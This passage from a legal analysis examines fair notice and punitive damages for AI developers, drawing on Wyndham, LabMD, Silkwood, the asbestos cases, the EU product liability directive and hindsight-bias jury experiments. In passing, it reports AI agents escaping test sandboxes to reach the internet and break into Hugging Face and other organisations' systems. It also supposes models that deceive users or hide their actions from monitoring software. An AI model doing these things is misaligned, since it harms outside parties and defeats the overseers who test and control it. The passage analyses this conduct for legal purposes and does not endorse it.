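Under the statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. Ambro read this as a cost-benefit test in which a company must compare the probability and size of the harm at its current level of security with the cost of stronger security. He accepted that some cases would be close, but thought a company had fair notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

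Wyndham's case was not close. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points in its network, rather than a weak one, that it left some customer files unencrypted, and that it never required some users to change factory-set passwords. The court thought the legal risk should have been "painfully clear" after the second attack.

Wyndham could also consult a guidebook that the FTC had published in 2007. In it, the agency recommended firewalls, strong passwords, encryption and a plan for responding to breaches, although it did not describe any of them as legally required. The FTC had also published four or five complaints against other companies before the first attack on Wyndham. Every allegation in the complaint against CardSystems Solutions closely matched something that Wyndham later did.

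The judges agreed with Wyndham that the settlements, in which companies admitted nothing, did little to show what the law required. They also thought it might be unfair to expect a company in 2008 to have read them. When they asked how a company would have known to do so, the FTC's lawyer answered that a careful general counsel pays attention to the agency. Wyndham still lost on this point because it had never claimed to be unaware of the documents.

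*Wyndham* is good authority for holding a company to an open-ended standard, but weaker for punishing one heavily. The court did not know what remedy the FTC would obtain, and it noted that civil laws with "quasi-criminal penalties" may have to be clearer. The court never decided whether Wyndham's security was in fact unfair. In December 2015 the parties settled, with Wyndham accepting 20 years of security obligations but paying no fine. The opinion's most useful point for near misses is that a practice can be unfair before it has injured anyone.

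### When vagueness helped the company

A written rule can still fail to give fair notice, as it did in the D.C. Circuit's *General Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1995). General Electric rinsed electrical transformers with solvent to remove PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. It distilled the dirty solvent to recycle some of it, then burned the rest. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) interpreted its disposal regulations as requiring the company to burn the whole mixture immediately, and fined it $25,000. Judge David Tatel accepted that interpretation as permissible, but cancelled the fine and the finding of liability because the regulations had not given fair warning of that interpretation. The EPA's own offices had disagreed about what the regulations meant.

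The D.C. Circuit had already reached a similar result in *Rollins Envtl. Servs. (NJ) v. EPA* (1991), another dispute over PCB solvent. It upheld the agency's reading of the regulation but set aside the penalty because the regulation was so uncertain. In both cases the agency could enforce its reading from then on, but the company escaped punishment for having guessed wrong.

A detailed regulation therefore gave General Electric less notice than the single vague word "unfair" gave Wyndham. The regulation had two sensible readings, and a careful company could choose the wrong one. It is hard to think of a reading of "unfair" that would have excused Wyndham. A statute that required AI developers to "isolate" dangerous tests would raise the same problem General Electric faced if a developer sensibly read it as allowing a filtered network connection and the regulator later decided that it allowed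 none.

*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) concerned a medical testing laboratory where an employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, exposing the personal data of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable security programme. The federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed that the laboratory's security had been unfair, but threw out the order because it did not specify what LabMD had to do or stop doing. Breaking such an order can lead to heavy penalties, and a judge asked to impose them could not have told whether LabMD had complied.

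*LabMD* is consistent with *Wyndham*, though it can look like a rejection of it. Wyndham wanted to stop the FTC from suing over past conduct, while LabMD was challenging an order about its future conduct. An agency writing an order for one company can be specific, so it has less excuse for leaving the company to guess what the order requires. Florida's attorney general faces this problem in asking a court to make OpenAI use third-party guardrails. *LabMD* does not bind the state court hearing that case, but its reasoning suggests that the judge should say which guardrails.

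### Punishment despite compliance

A company that follows written rules may expect to avoid liability. Kerr-McGee ran a plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel for nuclear reactors. In November 1974, tests over three days found plutonium on Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst there, and then in her apartment. She died in a car crash less than a week later. Her father sued Kerr-McGee over the contamination, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

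Kerr-McGee said it had met the federal safety rules. An official report found that the company's only violation during the incident was failing to record the dates of two urine samples. An appeals court cancelled the punitive award on the ground that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court reversed that decision five to four. The majority found that Congress had meant to leave victims their remedies under state law, including punitive damages. The dissenters objected that punitive damages are meant to change how a plant operates, so a state jury could in effect overrule the nuclear regulators.

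The decision is weaker support than it first appears for punishing an AI developer that has obeyed every rule. The Court was deciding which government could punish Kerr-McGee, not whether the company had fair notice, and it did not set out its guideposts on the size of punitive damages until twelve years later. Kerr-McGee never paid the $10 million award, because the appeals court ordered a new trial and the company settled in 1986 for $1.38 million without admitting liability.

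The company also had not complied perfectly. One of its own witnesses conceded that the amount of plutonium missing from the plant had exceeded the permitted limit. A federal official testified that he did not think Kerr-McGee had kept exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", which the regulations required. That phrase is an open standard, so even in the nuclear industry, where numerical limits are common, a company following written rules still had to judge how much care was enough.

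BMW had a better argument, because its executives could reasonably have read state disclosure laws as safe harbours. A safety rule normally sets only a minimum, and a company that meets it may still be required to do more. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that following official standards can be persuasive evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it, and that following industry practice isn't enough if the whole industry is careless. A developer that wants more protection needs a safe harbour, which some AI bills would provide.

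Compliance should still count for more when a court considers punishment. A jury may reasonably find that a developer should have done more than the rules required and make it compensate the victims. But the jury should also punish the developer only if there is evidence that the developer knew the rules were inadequate. There was such evidence in a case against Ford. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver and badly burned Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger. A jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million.

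Ford argued that when it designed the Pinto, it had no warning that California's punitive damages law could apply to a design decision. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a state appeals court answered that the ban on ex post facto laws covers only criminal penalties, and that California courts had already treated conscious disregard for other people's safety as malice. The second answer is stronger. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel system was dangerous at fairly low speeds, and its engineers knew of cheap ways to improve it. Ford could tell from this that it was taking a serious risk with its customers' lives, even though no federal standard for rear-end collisions yet applied to the Pinto.

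### What an AI developer could consult

A developer planning a hacking test in the summer of 2026 had no close equivalent of the FTC's guidebook. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework lists broad principles such as safety and resilience. As Choi noted in 2024, it leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment" and states that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure the risks. It does not tell a developer whether a test machine may have an internet connection.

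Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists more than a dozen lawsuits over suicides, killings and other harms involving chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a case against Character.AI, a chatbot company, and several complaints accuse OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety tests into a single week. A developer that now does the same has reason to expect a lawsuit from a victim. But a victim's complaint shows other companies only what one lawyer is prepared to argue, while an FTC complaint shows them what the regulator thinks, because the agency's commissioners vote on each complaint before it is issued.

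Even without guidance, some failures are easy to judge. The FTC's distinction between a weak firewall and no firewall would count against OpenAI, which had monitoring software but did not use it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Like Wyndham, which had already been hacked, OpenAI had earlier warning, because its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May. But Wyndham's first break-in had exposed hundreds of thousands of accounts, whereas nobody has reported that the agents harmed outsiders in May.

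Suppose another developer monitors every test with the best software available, and its agents escape through a flaw that nobody had noticed. A jury might still decide that reasonable care required a second monitoring system or disconnecting the tests from the internet completely. This developer had neither the precedents nor the familiar practice that Holmes thought made an open standard fair. The case for punishing it is much weaker, even if a court makes it pay for the damage.

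Choi suggests judging AI developers by customary care, as courts judge doctors. A doctor who follows an established school of practice has taken enough care, even if most doctors follow a different one. This standard would give developers better notice, because they could find out what their competitors do, but it would also excuse bad habits that the whole industry shares. Choi also wants someone to compile a list of the worst AI development practices, as the FTC and others have begun to do for cybersecurity. The list would not define how much care is enough, but it would be particularly useful for punishment, because a developer that did something on it would have little excuse.

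### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability. One reason is that the duty to take reasonable care covers almost any way a model might do harm, including an accident during an internal test or harm from a stolen model. Product liability law would not cover those two cases, because it usually applies to things that a company sells or distributes.

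He also thinks strict liability would discourage useful work. Suppose a user asks a model for code that a criminal could misuse but that most people want for good reasons. A developer that must pay for every misuse, however careful it was, will make the model refuse. Under negligence, the developer can argue that the benefits to other users justified the risk.

Ramakrishnan's argument about very large disasters directly opposes Weil's. A developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, the safer release gives it a better chance of persuading a jury that it was careful, and so of surviving. Ramakrishnan adds that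 lawyers can tell executives that following best practices offers some protection. That advice is useful only if the lawyers can find out what the best practices are, so his case for negligence partly depends on fair notice.

Weil objects that a negligence claim fails if no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system can itself be careless. He quotes a British judge who said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. He thinks a developer that defended itself by saying it could not make its model safe would invite punitive damages. His reply is persuasive if the developer knew how large the remaining risk was, but it does not help with dangers that nobody could have known about.

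Ramakrishnan also finds gaps in existing law, including one that matters for Hugging Face. Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage. He imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database and does no tangible damage, but forces the company to spend heavily on investigation and protection. He thinks tort law currently offers that company no remedy, and a court would have to create a new duty by borrowing from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Choi is more hopeful for victims, because courts have often made an exception for data breaches. If Ramakrishnan is right, OpenAI could argue that it had notice of a general duty to be careful, but not of a duty to protect Hugging Face from this kind of loss.

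He would base duties of this sort partly on promises. Many developers have told governments that they will guard against models that commit fraud or other serious wrongs, and he thinks courts could stop them from later denying that responsibility. He admits that this stretches the usual doctrine, since the victims may never have relied on the promises. The argument works better as an answer to the notice objection, because a company that has publicly accepted a responsibility can't claim to be surprised by it. But a voluntary promise does not give the company notice that breaking it will lead to punishment.

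### Does the malfunction rule give notice?

Victims may struggle to prove what a developer did wrong, because developers employ many of the leading experts, and independent testers are often former employees or depend on developers for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which a jury could infer that the developer was careless from a clear malfunction alone, such as a model encouraging a user to commit suicide. The victim would still have to show that the malfunction caused the harm. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

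Courts already allow similar inferences under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which applies to accidents that do not usually happen unless someone was negligent. If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, the patient does not have to show how it got there.

The malfunction rule would change only how a victim can prove carelessness, and developers would have to be no more careful than before. It is therefore less retroactive than a new safety standard, though not harmless. Chase's list in *Calder v. Bull* includes laws that allow a conviction on less evidence, so a legislature could not use the rule to make a criminal charge over past conduct easier to prove. But the list covers only criminal law, so a court could adopt the rule in a suit for compensation over a model released years earlier.

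How much notice the rule gives also depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan offers several definitions:

| What counts as a malfunction | What a developer could check before release |
|---|---|
| The model does something that would be a crime or intentional wrong if a person did it | Existing law on fraud, theft, hacking and similar acts |
| The model violates clear safety expectations that society holds | Public opinion, which may be divided or unformed |
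| The model acts against the developer's own specific intentions | The developer's own rules for the model |
| Courts leave the term undefined at first | Almost nothing until judges have decided some cases |

Criminal law gives the best notice, because everyone can look it up and a developer can't weaken it. If courts used the developer's own intentions as the standard, the developer would have a reason to write vaguer rules for its models. Ramakrishnan partly avoids this by also counting intentions the developer was negligent not to have, but a jury would then have to decide what those were.

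The definitions specify which behaviour a developer must prevent, but not how much testing would be enough. Inferring carelessness from a model's behaviour is also less secure than inferring it from a sponge left inside a patient. Hospitals have long experience of counting sponges, so a mistake strongly suggests carelessness. By the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all broken into other organisations' systems during tests. There is some evidence that all three companies were careless, but a jury can't tell from the break-ins alone whether careful developers would have had them too.

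Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. But a developer may also have tested sensibly and found nothing. His milder version of the rule is fairer to such a developer, because the jury may infer carelessness but doesn't have to, and the developer can show its test records. That seems a reasonable way to decide who pays for an injury.

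Courts should not award punitive damages without evidence of what a developer's executives knew. Ramakrishnan expects victims to keep looking for this evidence, because judges and juries usually award more when a defendant's conduct was worse. Without it, a jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction, infer recklessness from how shocking the malfunction was, and punish a developer without learning anything about what the developer did.

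He also suggests that legislatures penalise a developer after a catastrophe if it had not used a concrete precaution that a comparable company was already using and that might have prevented the harm. This test would give much better notice than a "reasonable care" standard, but only of precautions that companies make public, because a developer cannot copy a monitoring system that its competitor keeps secret.

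In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, with independent experts or officials checking their work. He changed his mind mainly because dangerous abilities have begun to appear and because the threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from looking for risks. Advance regulation would also help with fair notice, since a regulator that reviewed a test plan could tell the developer beforehand whether its precautions were adequate.

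## Asbestos: liability for dangers that could not have been known

A victim cannot win a negligence claim over a danger that no reasonable company could have known about. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed asbestos victims to win without showing that anyone could have known of the danger. Builders and factories used asbestos, a mineral fibre, as insulation because it does not burn.

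Pipefitters, power company workers and the families of men who had died brought six lawsuits against companies that made or distributed asbestos products. Breathing asbestos dust can scar the lungs and cause mesothelioma, a rare cancer. Symptoms take decades to appear, so people who had worked with asbestos since the 1930s were only beginning to sue. The plaintiffs said the products had carried no warning before the 1960s.

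The companies replied that nobody knew or could have known of the danger when they sold the products. They said doctors had thought asbestos harmed only workers in textile mills, because those workers breathed far more dust. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence, which excuses a manufacturer if the science of the day could not have revealed the danger.

The facts were in dispute, and a federal judge in Texas had already concluded that the industry could be said to have known of the danger by the mid-1930s. The New Jersey court assumed, without deciding, that the companies' account was true, and held by six votes to none that they still could not use the defence.

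New Jersey already imposed strict liability for defective products. Under that rule, a court assumes that the manufacturer knew of the danger and asks whether a careful manufacturer with that knowledge would have sold the product in the same form. A careful company that knew the dangers of asbestos would have printed a warning, which costs almost nothing, so asbestos sold without one was defective. The judges admitted that the assumed knowledge was "a legal fiction". The companies objected that nobody can warn of a danger that cannot be known. The court answered that it was deciding who should pay, not what the companies should have done, and that "culpability is irrelevant" to that decision.

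### The court's reasons

The court wanted the price of a product to include the cost of the injuries it causes. Manufacturers can buy insurance and add the premium to the price, so that those who profit from the product or use it share the cost. The companies objected that nobody can set a price for a danger nobody has predicted. The judges saw "some truth" in this, but still thought it better to spread the cost than to leave it with sick workers.

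The companies were right about prices, because a manufacturer cannot charge more for goods it has already sold. Suppose it sold 10 million bags of insulation in 1950 for $10 each and now faces $200 million in claims. It would have needed to charge another $20 a bag to cover them, so today's shareholders and customers will pay instead. The court's reply is still a good argument about fairness, since the company profited from the sales and the workers did not. But the workers can be compensated only if the company is able to pay, and Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy seven weeks after the decision, facing thousands of asbestos claims from across the country.

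Insurance would not necessarily have saved an asbestos manufacturer, because a danger discovered in a common material can produce claims against every manufacturer at once. Insurers cope better with house fires, which only a few of their customers have in any year. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) adds that insurers need to estimate the likelihood and size of a loss, but with AI the kinds of harm, their probability and their severity are all uncertain. Some insurers are trying out policies for chatbot errors, where the victims and losses are fairly easy to identify. For catastrophes, Tran points to nuclear accidents, where governments sometimes have to cover losses above the limit of private insurance. The argument for spreading costs therefore works for an AI system that gives a patient bad advice, but much less well for one that shuts down a country's hospitals.

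The court's next reason was that liability encourages research. What scientists know about a product depends partly on how much its manufacturers spend studying it. Making companies pay whether or not they knew of a danger gives them a reason to find it early, whereas a defence of ignorance would let an industry protect itself by not looking.

A ruling in 1982 could not change how much research a company did in 1940, so the argument that liability encourages research supports the rule only for products sold later. Even then, it applies only to undiscovered dangers that research could reveal. A company that expects to pay for dangers no research could reveal can only sell less or charge more. The argument is still unusually strong for AI, because developers do much of the research on the dangers of their own models and control outsiders' access to those models. They can therefore affect what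 a court will later regard as knowable.

The judges also doubted that juries could decide what had been knowable. Historians of science would have to speculate about what a researcher could have found in a given year and, if the industry had spent too little on research, what adequate spending would have revealed. Jurors might also think they were being asked whether the company was to blame, a question strict liability is meant to exclude.

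Refusing the defence simplifies a trial over compensation, but the problem returns when the plaintiff also seeks punitive damages. Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a blog post critical of *Beshada*, describes a New Jersey asbestos case in which the plaintiff sought such damages and planned to present detailed evidence of what the manufacturer had known. The manufacturer objected to also facing *Beshada*'s rule, so the plaintiff gave up the rule and tried to prove negligence. The jury found for the manufacturer. One verdict is weak evidence about juries in general, but the plaintiff's choice shows that the knowledge assumed under *Beshada* could not replace proof of actual knowledge when punitive damages were at stake.

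### Grey teeth and the retreat from *Beshada*

The New Jersey Supreme Court limited that ruling two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, had given her Declomycin, a tetracycline antibiotic, several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child. Her teeth came in grey. Lederle, the manufacturer, said nobody knew of this side effect when it wrote its information for doctors.

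The court held that a manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew or should have known about when it distributed the product. The judges wrote that "a warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing". They confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances rather than overruling it, and noted that the asbestos companies might have had information that should have alerted them early. Three of the judges who had decided *Beshada* joined the new opinion.

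*Feldman* still left manufacturers with a heavier burden than ordinary negligence law does. The manufacturer, not the victim, must prove what information was unavailable. It must keep up with research as an expert would and take complaints from doctors and customers seriously without waiting for conclusive studies. If it learns of a danger after the sale, it may have to tell the people who already have the product.

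The evidence about Lederle gives some support to the *Beshada* court's worry about juries, because a jury could reasonably have believed either side's expert about what Lederle should have known by 1960. A 1956 article reported that tetracycline collected in the growing bones and teeth of mice. In 1959 another researcher found dark stains on the teeth of 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had received massive doses. Feldman's expert thought Lederle should have started investigating in 1956. Lederle's expert answered that these findings did not show what normal doses would do, and that Declomycin had gone on sale only in 1959, too recently for anyone to have seen its effect on permanent teeth.

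It took two experts and years of research papers to decide what Lederle could have discovered, but little more than the company's own letter to decide what it knew by the end of 1962. On 16 November 1962 Lederle wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, proposing to warn on all its tetracycline products that they could discolour children's teeth. The FDA saw too little evidence about Declomycin in particular and at first left it out of the warning. Lederle kept selling Declomycin without a warning until December 1963, although eight doctors complained that year. The court found the evidence of Lederle's knowledge overwhelming and ordered a new trial.

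Other lawyers thought *Beshada* extreme. LSU Law's *Guide to Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a university teaching note, calls it a reaction to a cover-up by the defendants and says later cases have ignored it. That is slightly too strong, because lower courts still relied on *Beshada* in an asbestos case against General Motors and a brake company that reached the New Jersey Supreme Court in 1994. But New Jersey law now judges most products as of the time of sale. A statute quoted in the New Jersey Courts' jury instructions protects a manufacturer from a design-defect claim, with some exceptions, if no practical and technically feasible alternative existed when the product left its control.

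The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, took a similar position in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A restatement is an influential summary of the law that binds a court only if the court adopts it. In cases about designs and warnings, the Restatement counts only foreseeable risks. It thus departs from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which California's highest court suggested that juries should weigh a design's risks with hindsight. *A Voice of Reason* (Page 2002) notes that the Restatement also requires anyone suing over a design to show that a reasonable alternative existed.

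### New rules and new knowledge

Companies object to liability as retroactive when a court applies a new rule to an old sale, but also when it applies a rule that already existed and uses knowledge nobody had at the time of the sale. Only the first is retroactive law, because a company that sells a product when strict liability is already in force has notice that it will have to pay for hidden defects.

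*Lunsford v. Saberhagen Holdings, Inc*, decided by the Washington Supreme Court in 2009, is a clear example of a new rule applied to earlier conduct. In the summer of 1958, Oakley Lunsford worked with asbestos insulation at an oil refinery in Washington State. His son Ronald, who later developed mesothelioma, said his father had brought the fibres home on his clothes and tools. Washington's courts adopted strict liability for manufacturers in 1969 and for suppliers in 1975, and the Supreme Court applied it retroactively to the company that had taken over the insulation's supplier.

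They reasoned that the court had applied strict liability to the defendants in the cases that first announced it, so it had to treat everyone else the same way. They accepted that this could be hard on people who had relied on the old law. They said a court can limit a new rule to future events, but only when it announces the rule. In earlier cases about property, contracts and tax, Washington's courts had paid more attention to whether people had relied on the old law. An AI developer could make a similar argument if it had set its prices and bought its insurance when it could be liable only for negligence.

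The result was different when a legislature made the same change. South Carolina adopted strict liability by statute in 1974. In *Schall v. Sturm, Ruger Co., Inc* (1983), the South Carolina Supreme Court held that someone injured after that date could not use the statute against the maker of a product sold before it. Whether an old sale came under strict liability therefore depended partly on whether judges or legislators had made the rule. That is awkward for courts, because the company's need for notice is the same in both cases. Beswick's *Retroactive Adjudication* (2020) defends applying precedents to past events and argues that all five frameworks the U.S. Supreme Court has tried for making exceptions are flawed.

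Gary Schwartz, an American tort scholar, took up these problems in a 1983 article, *New Products, Old Products, Evolving Law, Retroactive Law*. According to Page, the article repeated his objection to "genuine strict liability", which would make companies pay for all harm associated with their products, defective or not. But Schwartz had also argued that strict liability was a smaller change than it seemed. Most manufacturing flaws, such as a badly welded joint, probably resulted from negligence that the victim couldn't prove. If so, a manufacturer held strictly liable had often broken the old negligence rule too, and had little reason to complain of surprise.

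This defence of strict liability does not cover *Beshada*, because a company that could not have known of a danger was not secretly negligent about it. The asbestos companies also faced both kinds of surprise. They had sold some of the products in the 1930s, and the New Jersey precedents the court relied on most dated from 1978 to 1981. But the dispute before the court was only about the companies' lack of knowledge of the danger.

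### Europe's defence for undiscoverable defects

European lawmakers decided in advance who should pay for such dangers. The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A model released before then stays under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

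The EU's 2024 product liability directive keeps a defence for "development risks". A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer itself knew. The manufacturer must prove this for the time of release and for any later period in which it still controlled the product. A developer that can still update its model may therefore lose the defence once researchers find a way to detect the flaw.

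Member states may drop the defence for undiscoverable defects by keeping exceptions they already have, or by creating new ones for particular types of product if the new exceptions serve the public interest and are proportionate. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg dropped the defence entirely, and Spain dropped it for food and medicines. A country could make AI developers pay for undiscoverable defects if it could justify treating them differently from other manufacturers.

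Either choice gives developers fair notice, because they can learn from the law before release whether they carry this risk. The directive also limits what they might owe, since it compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost private data, but does not provide for punitive damages. Companies cannot claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the July break-in.

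### Is an AI catastrophe unknowable?

The asbestos companies said that nobody could have known of the danger. AI developers can hardly say that about a catastrophe, because many of them have publicly warned of one. Tran writes that experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is and how it might happen, but this is disagreement about a known possibility. The asbestos companies' account was partly similar, since they accepted that heavy dust harmed mill workers but denied knowing that lighter dust could harm anyone else.

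But a developer may know that some AI systems could deceive their users and have no way to discover that its own will. Courts have faced the same problem with infected blood. In a 1975 case discussed in *Feldman*, a New Jersey patient received blood containing hepatitis that neither the hospital nor the blood bank could have detected. The court refused to apply strict liability, mainly because transfusions are so important to public health. An English judge reached the opposite result in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), under the national version of the 1985 European rules. The suppliers knew some blood carried hepatitis C, so they could not use the development risk defence, even though they had no test to show which bags were infected.

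If courts apply the English reasoning to AI, a developer that knows its type of system sometimes deceives people will have to compensate the victims, even if no available test could have found the fault in its particular model. This seems fair if the rule was in force at release, because the developer can decide whether the product is worth the risk, while the people it might harm usually have no say. Many of them would not be helped by a warning either. An insulation worker who reads a label can wear a mask, but Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's models, so it had no label to read.

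The case for compensation is weaker when a danger really was unknowable, but it is still reasonable, because the victim suffered the loss and the developer chose to sell the product and earned money from it. These reasons do not justify punishment. Punitive damages do not spread the victim's loss, which compensation has already covered, and they cannot encourage developers to find dangers that no research could reveal. If a court assumes that a developer knew of a danger so that it can compensate the victim, that assumption is not evidence of the developer's guilt.

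Punishment is a harder question when the developer knew that a catastrophe was possible but nobody could say how likely it was. A developer that honestly relied on one of the lower expert estimates may not have been reckless, but its own test results could change that. Suppose a developer's tests show in March that its model hides its actions from the software monitoring it, and the developer keeps selling the model unchanged until an accident in September. By March, that developer knew as much about its product as Lederle knew about its own when it wrote to the FDA, whatever experts thought about AI in general.

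## Jury experiments: how knowing the outcome changes the judgment of risk

Jurors must decide what a developer knew, or should have known, when it acted, but they already know what happened next. Psychologists have tested how well people can set that knowledge aside, and in several experiments the participants made much the same decision a jury would make in an AI case.

### The flood in Duluth

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or loose boats could jam under the bridge and flood the riverbank. An operator to raise the bridge would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under the rule given to all the students, the city should pay for an operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

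Some students acted as a planning committee, and 6 of 25 (24%) voted to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors in a case where the city had decided against hiring one and a flood had then damaged a bakery. They heard nearly the same testimony as the committee, and the judge told them to estimate the risk from what the city could have known when it decided. Even so, 15 of 26 jurors (58%) held the city liable for making the same choice as most of the committee.

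An exact limit did not protect the city, just as it did not protect Larkmoor, the hypothetical company whose jurors misjudged a risk of 1 in 5,000, because the jurors and the committee agreed on the rule but disagreed about the risk.

### The derailment

Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, tested how knowing the outcome affects decisions about punitive damages. They showed 277 adults eligible for jury service a video about a railway line that safety officials had declared hazardous. About a third were told of no accident and decided whether the railway should obey an order to stop its trains. The others learned that a train had derailed and spilled detergent into a river, devastating a trout hatchery, and decided whether the railway should pay punitive damages. Some participants answered as jurors and others as citizens giving a personal opinion.

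Hastie and Viscusi (1998), in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, compared these results with the answers of 95 state judges who had read a summary of the same case. Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, later published a fuller breakdown:

| Group | Against the railway, before an accident | Against the railway, after it | Estimated chance of a serious accident, before | Estimated chance, after |
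|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors | 37% | 59% | 37% | 56% |
| Citizens | 29% | 75% | 32% | 63% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

Participants who heard that the spill had cost $240,000 were about as likely to punish the railway as those who heard that it had cost $24 million.

Lempert's figures give little support to Hastie and Viscusi's conclusions that judges resist hindsight better than jurors and that courts should take decisions about punitive damages away from juries. Knowing the outcome raised the judges' estimate of the risk by 80% and the jurors' by 51%. The judges' verdicts were milder mainly because they had thought the railway safer to begin with. The judges had also signed up for a course in law and economics, which may have attracted those sympathetic to business.

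Lempert's more serious criticism is that the groups received different facts. Only the people deciding before the accident read that derailments usually do little harm and that a typical train carries at most one tank of detergent, and only those deciding afterwards heard that the railway had already lost on negligence. Hindsight may therefore not explain all of the gap. Exxon helped fund the research while it was appealing against the *Exxon Valdez* award. Lempert thought the funding was a reason to check the work carefully but not to dismiss it.

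A later experiment also counts against relying on judges. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave 84 German judges a criminal case, either with or without its outcome. The judges who knew the outcome thought the harm was more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

### Is the difference a mistake?

Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. If so, the two groups disagreed because of the committee's error rather than the jury's.

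In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2022) describe ten experiments with 2,043 participants. They used stories such as that of a strawberry farmer who spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. Some participants read that no flood came, and others read that a flood killed a worker and two children. Those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and the farmer more negligent. But when another group saw both endings side by side, about 80% gave a flood practically the same probability in both. Most people therefore seem to accept that the ending should not change the estimate, which is a good reason to call the difference between the first two groups' estimates a mistake.

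When deciding on punishment, however, about half the participants treated the unlucky farmer and the lucky one differently, even with both stories in front of them. Many people apparently think a worse result deserves a heavier punishment, so correcting their estimate of the risk will not remove all of the outcome's effect on punishment.

Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists three attempts to replicate the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments. One succeeded, with 890 participants, and two failed, including one in 2025. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of a related experiment, with 608 participants. The bias is probably real, but a court should not assume that it is equally strong in every case.

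### Attempts to reduce the effect

Warning jurors about hindsight has had little success. Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group of students the trial with an added instruction to remember that hindsight is always 20/20 and to imagine how events could have gone differently. In that group, 14 of 25 (56%) held the city liable, almost the same share as without the warning.

Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, suspected that such warnings come too late, and warned participants before they learned anything about the case. Among 132 people recruited online, those who received the warning estimated the chance of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for those who did not. This is encouraging, but all the participants knew about the injury when they made their estimates, so the warning may have removed only part of the bias or pushed the estimates too low.

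A court could also split the trial, so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they hear about the harm. Conklin points out that jurors would probably still guess that something had gone wrong, since there was a trial. The defence might call a psychologist to explain the bias, but Temple Law School's *I’m Not an Eye Doctor, But I’m Here to Help You* reports that courts are reluctant to admit such testimony.

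Kneer and Skoczeń reduced the effect of knowing the outcome most with an expert witness who stated that the chance of a flood had been 5%. Participants who read about the deaths then gave roughly the same probabilities as those who read that no flood came, and judged the farmer about equally negligent. But more than half of the participants still put the chance above 5%, and the farmer still received a heavier punishment when people had died.

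This remedy would be hard to use in a trial about an AI catastrophe because experts disagree so widely about the risk. An estimate that an independent reviewer recorded before release would be more useful. The reviewer could not know how the model would later fail, and would have less reason than the developer to play down the danger. Oeberst and Goeckenjan similarly suggest that in medical cases an expert should see only the information the doctor had. They admit that this cannot work once everyone has heard of the case, which is another reason to get the estimate early.

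### When a failure teaches something

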